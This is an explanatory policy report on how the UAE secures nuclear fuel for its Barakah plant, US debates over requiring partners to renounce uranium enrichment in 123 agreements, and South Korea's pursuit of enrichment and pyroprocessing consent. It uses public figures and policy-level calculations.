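A country that does not enrich uranium needs protection against a supplier that fails or refuses to deliver. The Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC), the state company that owns the Barakah plant, started by spreading its fuel purchases among suppliers. ENEC's *Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation Awards Nuclear Fuel Supply Contracts* (2012) announced six contracts worth about $3 billion for the plant's first 15 years.

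| Stage | Suppliers |
|---|---|
| Natural uranium | Uranium One (Canada), Rio Tinto (UK), Areva (France), Tenex (Russia) |
| Conversion into a form ready for enrichment | ConverDyn (US), Areva, Tenex |
| Enrichment | Urenco (based in the UK), Areva, Tenex |
| Fuel assemblies | KEPCO Nuclear Fuel (South Korea), with Framatome (France) as a second supplier since 2025 |

Having several suppliers protects ENEC against a bankruptcy, an accident at one plant or a political decision by one government. The protection is limited because Tenex claims to have won half of the supply. If Russia stopped deliveries, Urenco and Orano, Areva's successor, would need enough spare capacity to replace Tenex's share.

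ENEC depended even more on one company for fuel assemblies, the bundles of fuel rods that go into the reactor. Manufacturers design these for a particular reactor, and a new supplier must first qualify its product. KEPCO Nuclear Fuel made the assemblies for the first 12 fuel cycles and will supply six more, according to World Nuclear News' *Korea to supply more nuclear fuel for Barakah* (2026). In July 2025 ENEC signed a second contract with Framatome, which will make assemblies in Richland, Washington. American law will prevent imports of Russian reactor fuel after 2028, according to the Arms Control Association, so ENEC will probably have to send Richland uranium enriched outside Russia. In January 2024 ENEC had also invited bids for a plant in the Emirates to make assemblies from imported components, which Article 7 allows.

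Fuel stocks protect against a short interruption from any cause, including a war that closed the Gulf to shipping, when having several foreign suppliers would not help. Reactors like Barakah's usually refuel about every 18 months, so a missed delivery does not shut them down at once. ENEC could also store enriched uranium or finished assemblies. A year's supply of enriched uranium for the whole plant weighs only about 100 tonnes and would cost about $270 million at the average price implied by ENEC's 2012 forecast.

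The last resort is the IAEA's bank of low-enriched uranium, which opened in 2019 at a metallurgical plant in eastern Kazakhstan. The Emirates contributed $10 million to it. The bank can hold up to 90 tonnes and is for states that, because of exceptional circumstances, cannot buy fuel on the market or get it from another government. A buyer pays the market price and must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force and no unresolved safeguards dispute before the IAEA's board, but it does not have to renounce enrichment.

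The bank protects a state in good standing against a political boycott, but only for a while. If the IAEA sold the Emirates its entire stock, Barakah could run on it for less than a year. The bank stores its uranium as uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges use, so ENEC would still need a company to turn it into fuel assemblies. Russia keeps a reserve of 120 tonnes at Angarsk, and the United States has one of about 230 tonnes, but each government controls its own reserve and might be part of the boycott.

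These arrangements cannot protect the reactors themselves. In May 2026 a drone strike set fire to a generator outside Barakah's inner perimeter, and unit 3 lost its outside power supply. An IAEA mission later found the response effective, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026). Making fuel at home would not have reduced that danger, and an enrichment plant would have been another target, as Iran's enrichment sites were when American and Israeli forces bombed them in June 2025.

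### How much enrichment Barakah needs

The industry measures and sells enrichment in separative work units (SWU). An enrichment plant splits its feed, natural uranium, into a richer product and a poorer leftover called tails. The work required depends on the mass of each and on a "value function" of its concentration of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Here x is the share of uranium-235. The function is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets closer to either pure isotope. The separative work is the total value of what leaves the plant minus the value of what enters:

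SWU = P·V(product) + T·V(tails) − F·V(feed)

P, T and F are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms. This example uses 1 kg of product at 4.5 percent uranium-235, made from natural uranium at 0.711 percent, with tails at 0.25 percent.

1. The uranium-235 that enters has to equal the amount that leaves, so F = (4.5 − 0.25) / (0.711 − 0.25) = 9.22 kg. The tails weigh the remaining 8.22 kg.
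2. The value function gives 2.780 for the product, 5.959 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed.
3. The work is 2.780 + (8.22 × 5.959) − (9.22 × 4.869), or about 6.9 SWU.

Barakah generates 40 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. A reactor of this kind turns about 34 percent of its heat into electricity, so the plant must produce about 118 terawatt-hours of heat. Modern fuel typically yields around 50 gigawatt-days, or 1.2 terawatt-hours, of heat per tonne, so the plant needs roughly 100 tonnes of enriched uranium a year. Enriching all of it to 4.5 percent would take about 690,000 SWU.

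Enrichment for prompt delivery sold for about $200 per SWU in 2025. At that price, Barakah's enrichment would cost about $140 million a year, or a third of a cent per kilowatt-hour. That is plausible given ENEC's 2012 forecast, which works out to two thirds of a cent for uranium, conversion and enrichment together. But prices vary widely. In 2018 a SWU cost less than $40, which would have put the annual bill below $30 million.

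Commercial enrichment plants are much larger than Barakah would need. Georges Besse II in southern France cost around €3 billion and can produce about 7.5 million SWU a year, of which Barakah would use 9 percent. Orano is now adding 2.5 million SWU a year there for about €1.7 billion. At these two projects' costs per SWU, a plant just large enough for Barakah would cost €280 million to €470 million.

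At $200 per SWU, such a plant might pay for itself within several years, so enrichment could sometimes make economic sense for a country like the Emirates. But Orano already has the technology, the site and trained staff, and it spreads its fixed costs over many customers. The Emirates would have had to persuade a supplier to sell them centrifuges or spend years developing their own. They would also have risked low prices like those of 2018. Even the United States, which has the world's largest reactor fleet, has very limited civil enrichment capacity and struggles to meet its own needs, according to the Arms Control Association.

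An enrichment plant too small to be commercially useful can still make enough material for a bomb. By the same formula, producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent takes about 208 SWU. The IAEA uses 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the approximate amount from which a state could make one bomb. That much uranium-235 is contained in 28 kg of uranium at 90 percent, which takes about 5,800 SWU to produce. A plant that could fuel Barakah could therefore, with its centrifuges rearranged, produce enough for more than 100 bombs a year. A plant with 1 percent of that capacity could produce enough for about one a year.

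### Whether the pledge was a real concession

A sceptic can say that the United States approved nuclear exports in return for a promise that changed nothing, because the Emirates were never going to enrich uranium. When the agreement took effect, the country had no nuclear material under safeguards, no reactors and few nuclear engineers. It had also announced its decision not to enrich before it signed anything on nuclear energy with the United States. It could buy fuel from several suppliers, and an enrichment plant would have saved it a modest amount of money at best, many years later.

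This is largely right about 2009, but the promise also binds later governments. ENEC and KEPCO began talks in 2023 about two more reactors at Barakah. With six reactors, Barakah would need about a million SWU a year, and by then the country would have many more trained engineers. If enrichment prices stayed high or a neighbour began to enrich, an Emirati government might want its own enrichment plant. Article 7 rules that out unless Washington agrees to allow it. The Emirates can seek better terms if a neighbour gets them, which suggests that they saw some value in what they were giving up. This is weak evidence, though, because Egypt's 1981 agreement contains a similar clause.

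The option to enrich that the Emirates gave up has little economic value. If the price of enrichment doubled from $200 to $400 per SWU, Barakah's electricity would cost a third of a cent more per kilowatt-hour. The option's strategic value is harder to estimate, because it depends on whether a future government would want to be closer to being able to build a bomb. That possibility also makes the promise valuable to the United States and to the Emirates' neighbours.

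The pledge also means that other governments could object to an Emirati centrifuge laboratory whatever its purpose, before the country had made any enriched uranium. Without the pledge, they would have to argue about what the laboratory was for. The Additional Protocol, which the Emirates brought into force in December 2010, gives inspectors a better chance of finding such a laboratory.

A promise that requires little sacrifice is poor evidence of good intentions, since a government that secretly hoped to enrich later could have made the same one in 2009. But the penalty for breaking it has grown. In 2010 the United States could have punished a breach by stopping a project that existed mostly on paper. Now the Emirates could lose American parts and services for a plant that supplies up to a quarter of their electricity, as well as the second source of fuel assemblies that ENEC has just arranged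 in Washington State.

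## The attempt to make the pledge a general condition

On 5 August 2010 P.J. Crowley, a State Department spokesman, told reporters that the Emirati agreement was "the gold standard". The Obama administration otherwise tended to avoid the phrase, according to Kerr and Nikitin. Its officials already disagreed about whether to ask other countries for the same promise. The split became evident during the 2010 negotiations with Jordan and Vietnam, according to *Nuclear Non-proliferation Policy Letter No.0001* (2012), a bulletin of the Japan Atomic Energy Agency. Some officials, with allies in Congress, wanted the ban in every future 123 agreement, while others wanted to decide country by country. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), a Washington research institute, pointed out that the negotiating parties' interests and bargaining power would differ from one negotiation to the next.

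### How Washington settled on deciding case by case

The dispute affected many negotiations. NTI, a Washington group that works on nuclear dangers, listed as pending renewals with South Korea, China and Taiwan, and new agreements with Jordan, Vietnam and Saudi Arabia. The administration began a review in late 2010. Talks with Jordan and Vietnam slowed in 2011, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes to the review, the Arab Spring and the Fukushima disaster.

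On 10 January 2012 Daniel Poneman, the Deputy Secretary of Energy, and Ellen Tauscher, an Under Secretary of State, wrote to members of Congress that they would negotiate "on the basis of a case-by-case review", as Arms Control Today's *Officials Spell Out Nuclear Trade Policy* reported. One recipient of the letter complained in The National Interest's *Obama's Nuclear Misstep* that the administration had given up a chance to make the Emirati terms the basis of all American nuclear trade. By July 2012 officials were reviewing the policy for the third time, according to Arms Control Law's *Gold Standard Policy Under Review* (2012). In December 2013 the administration announced that it would not require every partner to renounce enrichment and reprocessing.

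A month later senators questioned Poneman and Thomas Countryman, an Assistant Secretary of State, about the decision. The record of the hearing, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Section 123* (2015), contains most of the arguments Americans still have about the pledge. Senator Jeanne Shaheen recalled that the 2012 letter had listed a partner's politics and laws, proliferation concerns and "negotiability" as considerations. Countryman added to the list the threats that a country and its neighbours perceive. "Negotiability" is an awkward criterion because a government can reduce what Washington asks of it by objecting strongly enough to the pledge.

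Poneman defended the approach with the example of Vietnam, which had no plans to enrich uranium but did have a stock of highly enriched uranium. He preferred to use American bargaining power to get this dangerous material out of the country, which the United States and Russia did in 2013, rather than to obtain a promise not to enrich.

Later presidents also signed agreements without the ban, but American officials kept asking for it in the Middle East. Sharon Squassoni, a former State Department official, writes in Arms Control Today's *Saudi Arabia's Gilded Nuclear Sweetheart Deal* (2026) that the United States long treated the ban and an Additional Protocol as minimum requirements for partners in the region. The second Trump administration dropped both for Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 it also ended American opposition to enrichment in South Korea. Squassoni calls this a "tectonic shift"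 in export policy, because the United States had previously tolerated some foreign fuel-making programmes but had not encouraged new ones.

### The agreements since 2009

The table lists the partners that have signed a 123 agreement since the Emirates did, with dates from Kerr and Nikitin. "Consent rights" means the ordinary approval rights that the Atomic Energy Act requires, whether Washington gives its approval case by case or in advance.

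| Partner | Signed | In force | Terms on enrichment and reprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | May 2009 | December 2009 | Binding ban |
| Australia | May 2010 | December 2010 | Consent rights |
| Taiwan | December 2013 | June 2014 | Binding ban |
| Vietnam | May 2014 | October 2014 | Consent rights, and a statement of intent to buy fuel abroad |
| China | April 2015 | October 2015 | Consent rights |
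| South Korea | June 2015 | November 2015 | Consent rights, with a procedure for agreeing on enrichment below 20 percent |
| Norway | June 2016 | January 2017 | Consent rights |
| United Kingdom | May 2018 | December 2020 | Consent rights |
| Mexico | May 2018 | November 2022 | Consent rights |
| Philippines | November 2023 | July 2024 | Consent rights |
| Singapore | July 2024 | December 2024 | Consent rights |
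| Thailand | January 2025 | July 2025 | Consent rights |
| Saudi Arabia | July 2026 | Before Congress | Consent rights, with a path to enrichment after a joint study |

Kerr and Nikitin write that no other American agreement contains the Emirati ban, but Taiwan's does too. Some of the later agreements may include a statement of intent like Vietnam's, but such a statement would not bind the partner.

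Of the 12 partners that signed agreements after the Emirates did, only one accepted the ban. This count overstates resistance to the pledge because it includes China and the United Kingdom, which already have nuclear weapons and for which the pledge would make no sense. It is also unclear how many of the others Washington asked. At the 2014 hearing, Senator Bob Corker, the committee's senior Republican, complained that American negotiators did not even open with the gold standard. Countryman replied that they began by describing what they were looking for, but he did not claim that they always requested a ban. The table therefore does not show how many governments would have refused the pledge if they had no other way to get an agreement.

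Many more partners have accepted the other part of the congressional gold standard, the Additional Protocol. Of the 25 partners with agreements in force, only Argentina and Brazil do not apply one. A protocol does not prohibit any peaceful activity, and most of the world has accepted one, so a government that signs does not give up anything its neighbours have kept.

Many existing partners will never face a renewal at which Washington could ask for the ban. Eleven of the 25 agreements renew automatically or have no end date. The first term of Turkey's agreement ended in 2023 and that of Euratom's in April 2026, but both agreements remain in force. Egypt's agreement, by contrast, had no renewal clause and was due to expire in December 2021, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance*. Kerr and Nikitin no longer list it among the agreements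 in force.

### Taiwan, Vietnam and Jordan

Article 7 of Taiwan's agreement contains much the same ban as Article 7 of the Emirati one. When supporters of the gold standard learned that Taiwan would accept it, they welcomed the news as a sign that the standard was spreading. Arms Control Wonk's *Taiwan and the ‘Gold Standard’* (2012) objected that Taiwan was a poor model because Washington had more leverage over its nuclear activities than over any other country's.

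The testimony before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee supports that objection. American companies supplied all of Taiwan's reactors, and the United States supplied their fuel. Because of Taiwan's unusual diplomatic status, IAEA inspections there depend on a three-way agreement with the United States, which lasts only as long as the 123 agreement does. If the 123 agreement lapsed, Taiwan could not import from any country new material or equipment that needs safeguards. Taiwan had also announced in 2011 that it would phase out nuclear power, so it would have had little use for a fuel plant.

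Vietnam had more choice. It planned up to 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2030 and had already signed preliminary agreements with Russia and Japan. It stated in the preamble to its American agreement that it intended to buy fuel on the world market and not to acquire sensitive technology. Corker asked why a government content to buy its fuel would not commit to that in a binding article. Countryman answered that many countries would rather have no agreement than give up a theoretical right forever. He pointed out that Vietnam had brought an Additional Protocol into force since the talks began and joined other nonproliferation arrangements, which a breakdown over the ban might have prevented.

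Jordan has uranium deposits and resisted the ban. Poneman doubted that countries with a few reactors had much real demand for enrichment, because it costs so much. But foreign officials had complained to him that nobody in their governments had wanted to enrich until Washington raised the subject. Jordan still has no 123 agreement. This is the worst of the three results for the United States, because Washington has neither a Jordanian promise not to enrich nor consent rights over any Jordanian fuel.

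### Who accepts the ban

Whether a country accepts the ban does not depend simply on its plans to make fuel, its reliance on American protection or the threat from its neighbours. Vietnam had no plans to make fuel but still declined to be bound. The Emirates, Taiwan and South Korea all rely on American protection, yet South Korea pressed for the right to enrich and reprocess. The Emirates accepted the ban while Iran was enriching uranium across the Gulf, and Taiwan accepted it despite the threat from China, but Saudi Arabia refused it with Iran in mind.

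Alternative suppliers seem to matter more. Taiwan had none, because even a foreign vendor needed the American agreement. Vietnam could turn to Russia or Japan. The Emirates could probably have bought French reactors, but only at a much higher price.

Setting a good example also mattered more to the Emirates than to the other governments. Poneman told the committee that it was the Emirates' main concern. They were starting a nuclear programme in the Gulf and needed to reassure Congress and their neighbours, and the pledge did this without requiring them to give up much. South Korea already had a large nuclear industry and had less need to offer that reassurance.

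The United Arab Emirates accepted the pledge because it wanted the reputation, and Taiwan because it could hardly refuse. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but both look hard to repeat. Very few countries depend on one supplier as Taiwan does, and the reputational benefit shrinks as more governments get reactors without making the pledge.

### Bills to make agreements without the pledge harder to pass

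Members of Congress who wanted a general condition tried to change how Congress reviews agreements. In 2011 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill under which an agreement without a legal ban on enrichment and reprocessing could take effect only if Congress voted for it. Representatives Ileana Ros-Lehtinen and Brad Sherman later reintroduced the bill as H.R. 3677. In 2014 Corker suggested a similar change in the Senate.

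These proposals would have changed what happens when Congress is divided or does nothing, without prohibiting any agreement. An ordinary agreement now takes effect unless its opponents can override a veto. Under the House bill, an agreement without the pledge would have taken effect only if both chambers approved it. An American negotiator could then have told a foreign government that accepting the ban was the only reliable way to get an agreement through Congress.

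Sokolski argued before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that without such a rule the executive branch would eventually abandon the pledge. Marvin Fertel, head of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby, was more worried about delay than rejection. American companies compete with foreign governments that can offer finance or take back spent fuel, and a customer might not wait for an uncertain vote. Sokolski replied that Congress could set itself a deadline. That would address the delay, but customers would still be unsure of the result.

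None of these bills became law, nor did a later one by Senators Marco Rubio and Edward Markey, which would have applied only to Saudi Arabia and required both the ban and an Additional Protocol. The Arms Control Association notes that Rubio, as Secretary of State, then co-signed the memorandum supporting a Saudi agreement that has neither. Congress did act on the Additional Protocol through the 2019 law, which makes the President justify an agreement without one. As recently as November 2025, the leaders of both parties on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Jim Risch and Jeanne Shaheen, said that any Saudi agreement should meet the gold standard.

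### Whether one rule should apply to everyone

Supporters of a uniform rule think that exceptions weaken the American position in every later negotiation. In a September 2012 letter published by NPEC (2012), Sokolski's centre and other signatories asked President Obama to require the pledge from all states without nuclear weapons. Squassoni told senators that without a consistent American policy, each government can ask why it deserves worse terms than another friend of the United States. A fixed rule would spare negotiators that argument. Markey predicted that South Korea would demand at least what Vietnam had received. Senator Robert Menendez, who chaired the committee, was troubled by a comparison with Iran. An interim agreement then allowed Iran to continue some enrichment, while the Emirates, an American partner, had given it up.

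They also distrust predictions about who will stay friendly. Markey reminded the committee that the Ford and Carter administrations had planned to sell six nuclear power plants to the Shah of Iran. Most 123 agreements last about 30 years, and a government can fall long before one expires. Countryman answered that a hostile successor would ignore a legal promise anyway. That is a fair point about a revolution but less convincing about an ordinary change of government, because an elected successor or a new king may want to keep the reactors running and would have something to lose by breaking the agreement.

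Opponents mainly argue that a country which refuses the pledge will buy elsewhere, and the United States will lose the controls it could have had. NEI Nuclear Notes (2013), the Nuclear Energy Institute's blog, claimed that insisting on the gold standard would have the opposite of its intended effect. Poneman warned the committee against a perfect policy that applied to none of the market. Former senior officials, including Brent Scowcroft and James Schlesinger, had made a similar argument to Obama in 2013. They cited a fall in the American share of world exports between 1994 and 2008, from 11 to 7 percent for reactors and their parts and from 29 to 10 percent for nuclear fuel.

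These figures make it hard to believe that Washington could impose the pledge by itself. But signing more agreements does not necessarily give it more control. If Vietnam had signed an agreement and then bought Russian reactors and Russian fuel, American consent rights would not have covered the fuel. The negotiation itself produced the benefits that Countryman described, such as Vietnam's Additional Protocol, but the added benefit of consent rights depends on actual American sales.

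The industry's sales forecasts also deserve some scepticism. Fertel told the committee that an agreement with Vietnam could bring $10 billion to $20 billion in exports. Markey had examined every export licence issued under 123 agreements since 1996, and found that sales of reactor technology made up less than 1 percent of the industry's profits. Nuclear fuel accounted for 86 percent of the exports, so the industry stood to gain from the ban it opposed, which would stop customers from making their own fuel. Congress approved an agreement with India in 2008 partly in the hope of reactor sales, but no American company has sold India a reactor since, according to the Arms Control Association. By contrast, Fertel himself testified that the project in the Emirates, which had accepted the ban, brought American suppliers more than $2 billion.

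Corker also asked at the hearing whether countries would accept the ban more readily if the agreements were shorter. Poneman wanted the agreements to last as long as possible, because they contain the other controls, but he thought a government might give up enrichment more easily if it could revisit that decision in ten years. A ten-year pledge would be less useful to Washington than one that lasted as long as the agreement, especially if it expired just as the country had trained enough engineers to build an enrichment plant. It would still be more useful than a statement of intent, which a government can abandon at any time.

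### What supplier pressure has achieved

The United States has stopped fuel-cycle programmes before, mostly when it dominated the market. Squassoni testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Ford administration banned exports of reprocessing technology after India's 1974 test and opposed reprocessing in South Korea and Taiwan. Both had weapons programmes that they later abandoned.

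Taiwan's effort reportedly began in the mid-1960s and continued into the 1980s. It involved a Canadian research reactor, heavy water production and work on separating plutonium. American diplomats protested repeatedly in the mid-1970s, and Squassoni credits American engagement with helping to pull Taiwan back. The case is good evidence that pressure can work on a government that depends on one supplier. But Taiwan also needed American military support, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from nuclear trade. Pressure can also take a long time to work, since the programme apparently continued for years after those protests.

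As broader evidence, Fertel told the committee that he knew of no country that had developed weapons after signing an agreement under the stricter 1978 law. The controls may have worked, but the record would look the same if governments that wanted weapons had avoided such agreements. The Khan network's customers, for example, got their centrifuge technology without an export licence.

The American position is much weaker now. The United States supplied the entire non-communist market for enriched uranium in 1969 but only about half of it in 1987. Sokolski therefore told senators that they were concentrating on the wrong governments. He thought Washington should press other suppliers to demand the pledge too, because a customer that can buy the same reactor from a less demanding seller has little reason to accept it. Squassoni thought this was possible because suppliers increasingly depend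 on each other's parts and designs, as with the Korean reactors in the Emirates.

Exporters have followed American practice before. The United States, Canada, Australia and Japan all required their customers to accept comprehensive safeguards more than a decade before the Nuclear Suppliers Group did in 1992. The group acted after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, and it asked customers to accept inspections, not to give up a technology. On enrichment and reprocessing, the group rejected Bush's proposed ban and took seven years to agree on the milder criteria of 2011.

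## South Korea and enrichment by American consent

South Korea runs 26 reactors, which supply nearly 30 percent of its electricity, and it exports its own reactor design. But it has no commercial plant for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. Unlike the Emirates, it has never promised the United States that it would forgo either. Washington has instead held South Korea back with pressure, consent rights and postponed decisions.

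### From the reprocessing plan of the 1970s to the disclosures of 2004

President Park Chung-hee explored building nuclear weapons in the 1970s because he feared North Korea and thought American troops might leave. Orta (2026), in *Rethinking the U.S.-South Korea 123 Agreement in a New Strategic Era*, describes how Park's government tried to buy sensitive technology abroad. Washington responded by making further nuclear cooperation depend on a commitment to peaceful uses.

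South Korea joined the NPT in April 1975 but still planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France, which the treaty allowed under safeguards. It gave up the purchase in early 1976, after American officials warned that going ahead would endanger nuclear cooperation and the wider relationship. The warning was credible because an American company was building South Korea's first power reactor and American soldiers were defending the country.

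In 1992 the two Koreas declared that neither would possess "nuclear reprocessing and uranium enrichment facilities". This pledge resembles the Emirati one in content, but South Korea made it to North Korea, which broke it and used both technologies to make weapons. American officials still relied on the declaration when they negotiated with Seoul in the early 2010s. According to Orta, they feared that a South Korean plant would effectively end the declaration, and they wanted to keep it in case North Korea returned to disarmament talks. That argument has weakened as the North's arsenal has grown, because a state has little reason to keep a reciprocal promise for decades after the other side has broken it.

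South Korea also broke its reporting obligations. In 2004, the year its Additional Protocol entered into force, it told the IAEA that scientists at a state institute had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 and separated plutonium in the early 1980s, without declaring either. They had enriched only about 0.2 grams of uranium, a little of it to 77 percent, and separated less than a gram of plutonium. The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge. The IAEA's board said the failures to report were of serious concern but did not refer the case to the Security Council.

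These experiments made it harder for Seoul to argue that its record alone should earn it American consent to enrich, though they did not bring South Korea close to a bomb. Its record since then has been good. In November 2026 the American ambassador to the IAEA pointed out that the agency had concluded every year since 2007 that all South Korean nuclear material was in peaceful use, according to VOA's *미국 “IAEA-한국 핵잠 검증 협의 환영*.

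### How pyroprocessing works

South Korean researchers want to treat spent fuel by pyroprocessing, which uses molten salt and electric current. Conventional reprocessing dissolves the fuel in acid and can produce pure plutonium. Pyroprocessing has four main steps:

1. Operators cut up the spent fuel behind heavy shielding and heat it to drive off some of the radioactive gases.
2. They put it into molten lithium chloride and apply a current, which removes the oxygen and turns the fuel into metal.
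3. They dissolve the metal in a second bath of molten salt, where a current collects most of the uranium on a solid electrode.
4. A liquid metal electrode then collects the plutonium, along with other heavy elements such as neptunium, americium and curium. Most of the lighter fission products stay in the salt as waste.

The mixed metal would become fuel for sodium-cooled fast reactors, which can split heavy elements that ordinary reactors mostly leave behind. South Korea has no commercial reactor of this kind, so it would have to develop the reactor as well as the plant.

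South Korean officials argue that pyroprocessing poses less proliferation risk than conventional reprocessing because the plutonium stays mixed with other elements. Aju News reports a common version of this claim, that the product is too hot and radioactive to use in a weapon. The United States nevertheless treats pyroprocessing as a form of reprocessing.

The South Korean argument is stronger for theft by terrorists than for misuse by a government. A terrorist group would struggle to handle the mixed metal or make a bomb from it. But a government with trained chemists could extract the plutonium in a small conventional plant. The metal would be much easier to work with than spent fuel, because pyroprocessing has already removed most of the fission products that make spent fuel dangerous to handle. Inspectors would also find it harder to account for plutonium spread unevenly through salt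 and metal than for plutonium in a uniform solution.

Even a modest reprocessing plant would separate a lot of plutonium. Spent fuel from an ordinary reactor is about 1 percent plutonium, so a plant that treated 100 tonnes a year would separate about a tonne. The IAEA uses 8 kg as the approximate amount needed for one bomb, so a tonne would be enough for about 125.

In 2011 South Korea and the United States began a ten-year joint study of pyroprocessing and other ways to manage spent fuel. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute worked with the Idaho and Argonne national laboratories in the United States. A joint committee approved the final report in September 2021, but the South Korean government started its own review of the research without disclosing the results, according to Asia Economy's *10 Years of Research and Reexamination*. Aju News reports that the study recommended further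 research toward commercial use. Kim reports in *Official Approval of Korea-US Joint Research Report* that the science ministry denied the work had reached the demonstration or commercial stage. Orta writes that the ministry described the findings on feasibility as largely inconclusive.

In *Why joint US-South Korean research on plutonium separation raises nuclear proliferation danger* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Frank von Hippel and Jungmin Kang, two longtime critics of plutonium separation, attacked a leaked copy. They accused the laboratories of "deliberate blindness" to the costs and the risk of proliferation, and said the American laboratories had encouraged South Korea's interest because they wanted to work on plutonium separation themselves. The criticism has some force even for readers who don't share their general view of plutonium, because researchers who hope to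 continue a programme are poorly placed to decide whether it should go ahead.

The study gave neither government a reason to change its mind. A senior American official quoted in Law in Action's *The Secret Nuclear Weapons Capabilities of States* expected conclusions on feasibility and proliferation to take "at least three or four more years". That time had passed by July 2026, when Orta was still calling for a clearer timetable.

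### What the 2015 agreement allows

The United States and South Korea began negotiating a new 123 agreement in October 2010, because the old one would expire in March 2014. South Korea wanted advance consent to enrich and reprocess. The talks took so long that Congress had to extend the old agreement by two years. Robert Einhorn, who had led the American side, said in October 2013 that the answer on enrichment and reprocessing was "not now" rather than "no, never".

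The agreement of June 2015 followed that approach, keeping American consent rights and setting out how the United States might later give advance consent. Countryman (2015), in *Testimony of Assistant Secretary Thomas M. Countryman*, told senators that a new High-Level Bilateral Commission would examine enrichment and reprocessing options. The American deputy secretary of energy and a South Korean vice foreign minister would lead the commission, with working groups on spent fuel, fuel supply, nuclear security and exports. If its studies were satisfactory, the two governments could agree in writing on what enrichment or reprocessing South Korea might do. The agreement limits any enrichment approved this way to below 20 percent.

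The conditions for pyroprocessing are stricter. According to the Arms Control Association's *S. Korea, U.S. Sign Civil Nuclear Pact* (2015), both governments must find it technically feasible, economically viable and acceptable on nonproliferation grounds. They must also agree that it would not significantly increase the risk of proliferation, that they would detect any diversion in time, and that South Korea would not build up more plutonium and related elements than it reasonably needed. The State Department's proliferation assessment called the judgment about risk "subjective" and left it to the Secretary of Energy, so South Korea could meet every technical condition and still be refused.

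South Korea did get some immediate freedom with spent fuel. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Republic of Korea Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* notes that the country has advance permission to ship spent fuel abroad for reprocessing into new fuel, though it had no plans to. South Korea may also examine used fuel rods and operate a research facility for the first stage of pyroprocessing. That stage turns spent fuel into metal but does not separate the plutonium. At a 2015 Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, *Reviewing the Civil Nuclear Agreement with the Republic of Korea*, a senator worried about including this facility and the enrichment path in the agreement, given the situation on the peninsula.

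The agreement lasts 20 years, with one automatic extension of five, instead of the usual 30 or more. A congressional analyst told the Arms Control Association that South Korea had insisted on the shorter term so it could reopen the question sooner. He also thought the text let each government "spin it positively", since Washington had not consented and Seoul had not given up. A former congressional staffer predicted that American officials would eventually give in, because "friends are often harder to say no to".

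That has not happened, partly because the commission lapsed after meeting in 2016, 2017 and 2018. Diplomats were busy at the time with a dispute between Westinghouse and Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), the state-owned reactor operator, over rights to the Korean reactor design. Without meetings, South Korea had no practical way to obtain the studies and written agreement it needed, and the United States did not have to reject a request.

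The usual gap in consent rights exists here too, so on paper South Korea could enrich non-American uranium in a plant that uses no American technology. It has not tried this, probably because its nuclear industry needs American cooperation in other ways. Washington could, for example, hold up South Korea's next export of its American-derived reactor. Ignoring American objections would also put at risk the alliance that protects South Korea from North Korea.

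### Why Seoul compares itself with Japan

Japan's 1988 agreement with the United States gave it the advance consent that South Korea wants. The consent lets Japan reprocess American-controlled fuel in approved plants at home, as well as in Europe. Law in Action reports that the talks with Seoul reached a stalemate after South Korea demanded the same right.

| Activity involving material under the agreement | South Korea (2015) | Japan (1988) |
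|---|---|---|
| Shipping spent fuel abroad for reprocessing | Advance consent | Advance consent |
| Reprocessing at home | Possible only after a satisfactory study and a written agreement | Advance consent for approved plants |
| Enriching uranium below 20 percent | Possible only after consultation and a written agreement | Advance consent |

Seoul calls this unfair because both countries are American allies with large reactor fleets, and both belong to the NPT and accept the Additional Protocol. The Arms Control Association adds that Euratom and India also have consent for the life of their agreements, and that China was to receive similar treatment in 2015. South Korea can complain that Washington trusts it less than India, which stayed outside the NPT.

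The main difference is that most of these partners already had fuel-cycle plants. Japan was running a reprocessing plant at Tokai before Congress tightened the law in 1978, so advance consent let the United States supervise an existing programme, whereas in South Korea it would allow a new one to start. This distinction is reasonable if the aim is to limit the number of countries that can make weapons material. But South Korea has no such programme partly because it gave in to American pressure in 1976, while Japan kept its programme and received generous terms.

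Japan's experience also gave American officials a reason not to repeat the arrangement. Japan has about 45 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France, because its reactors have used much less than it has separated. A former American official told the Arms Control Association that officials "don't want to see another Japan happen". This explains the limit on stockpiles in the South Korean agreement, which he said no other agreement contained. Japan's surplus shows that a government can receive consent for an energy programme and then separate far more plutonium than the programme uses, though Seoul can fairly reply that it should not be restricted because of what Japan did.

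### The joint fact sheet and the talks of 2026

In a joint fact sheet issued in November 2025, after President Trump and President Lee Jae Myung held a summit in South Korea, the United States agreed to support a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, in line with the existing agreement and American law. Lee said he had secured American support and called it a very significant step. His security adviser, Wi Sung-lac, said the two sides had worked on this part "until the very last minute", according to The Korea Daily's *The Korea-U.S. fact sheet and what it means*. American policy had clearly softened, but the United States did not consent to any enrichment or reprocessing in the fact sheet itself.

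By January 2026 an interagency team in Seoul was coordinating the South Korean position. On 30 January four Democratic senators wrote to Trump with their concerns. Orta found policymakers in Washington generally less enthusiastic than those in Seoul. Park Yoon-joo, South Korea's first vice foreign minister, and Allison Hooker, a US under secretary of state, led the first formal talks in Seoul on 2 and 3 June. They agreed to produce results as soon as possible and to review progress during the year, Reuters reported.

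The two sides had not scheduled a second round by the end of October. *Seoul's deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* (Ji, 2026) attributes much of the delay to money. The fact sheet also included tariff concessions and $350 billion of South Korean investment in the United States. The nuclear commitments do not legally depend on the investment, but South Korea's National Security Office has acknowledged that delays in investment projects held up the security talks.

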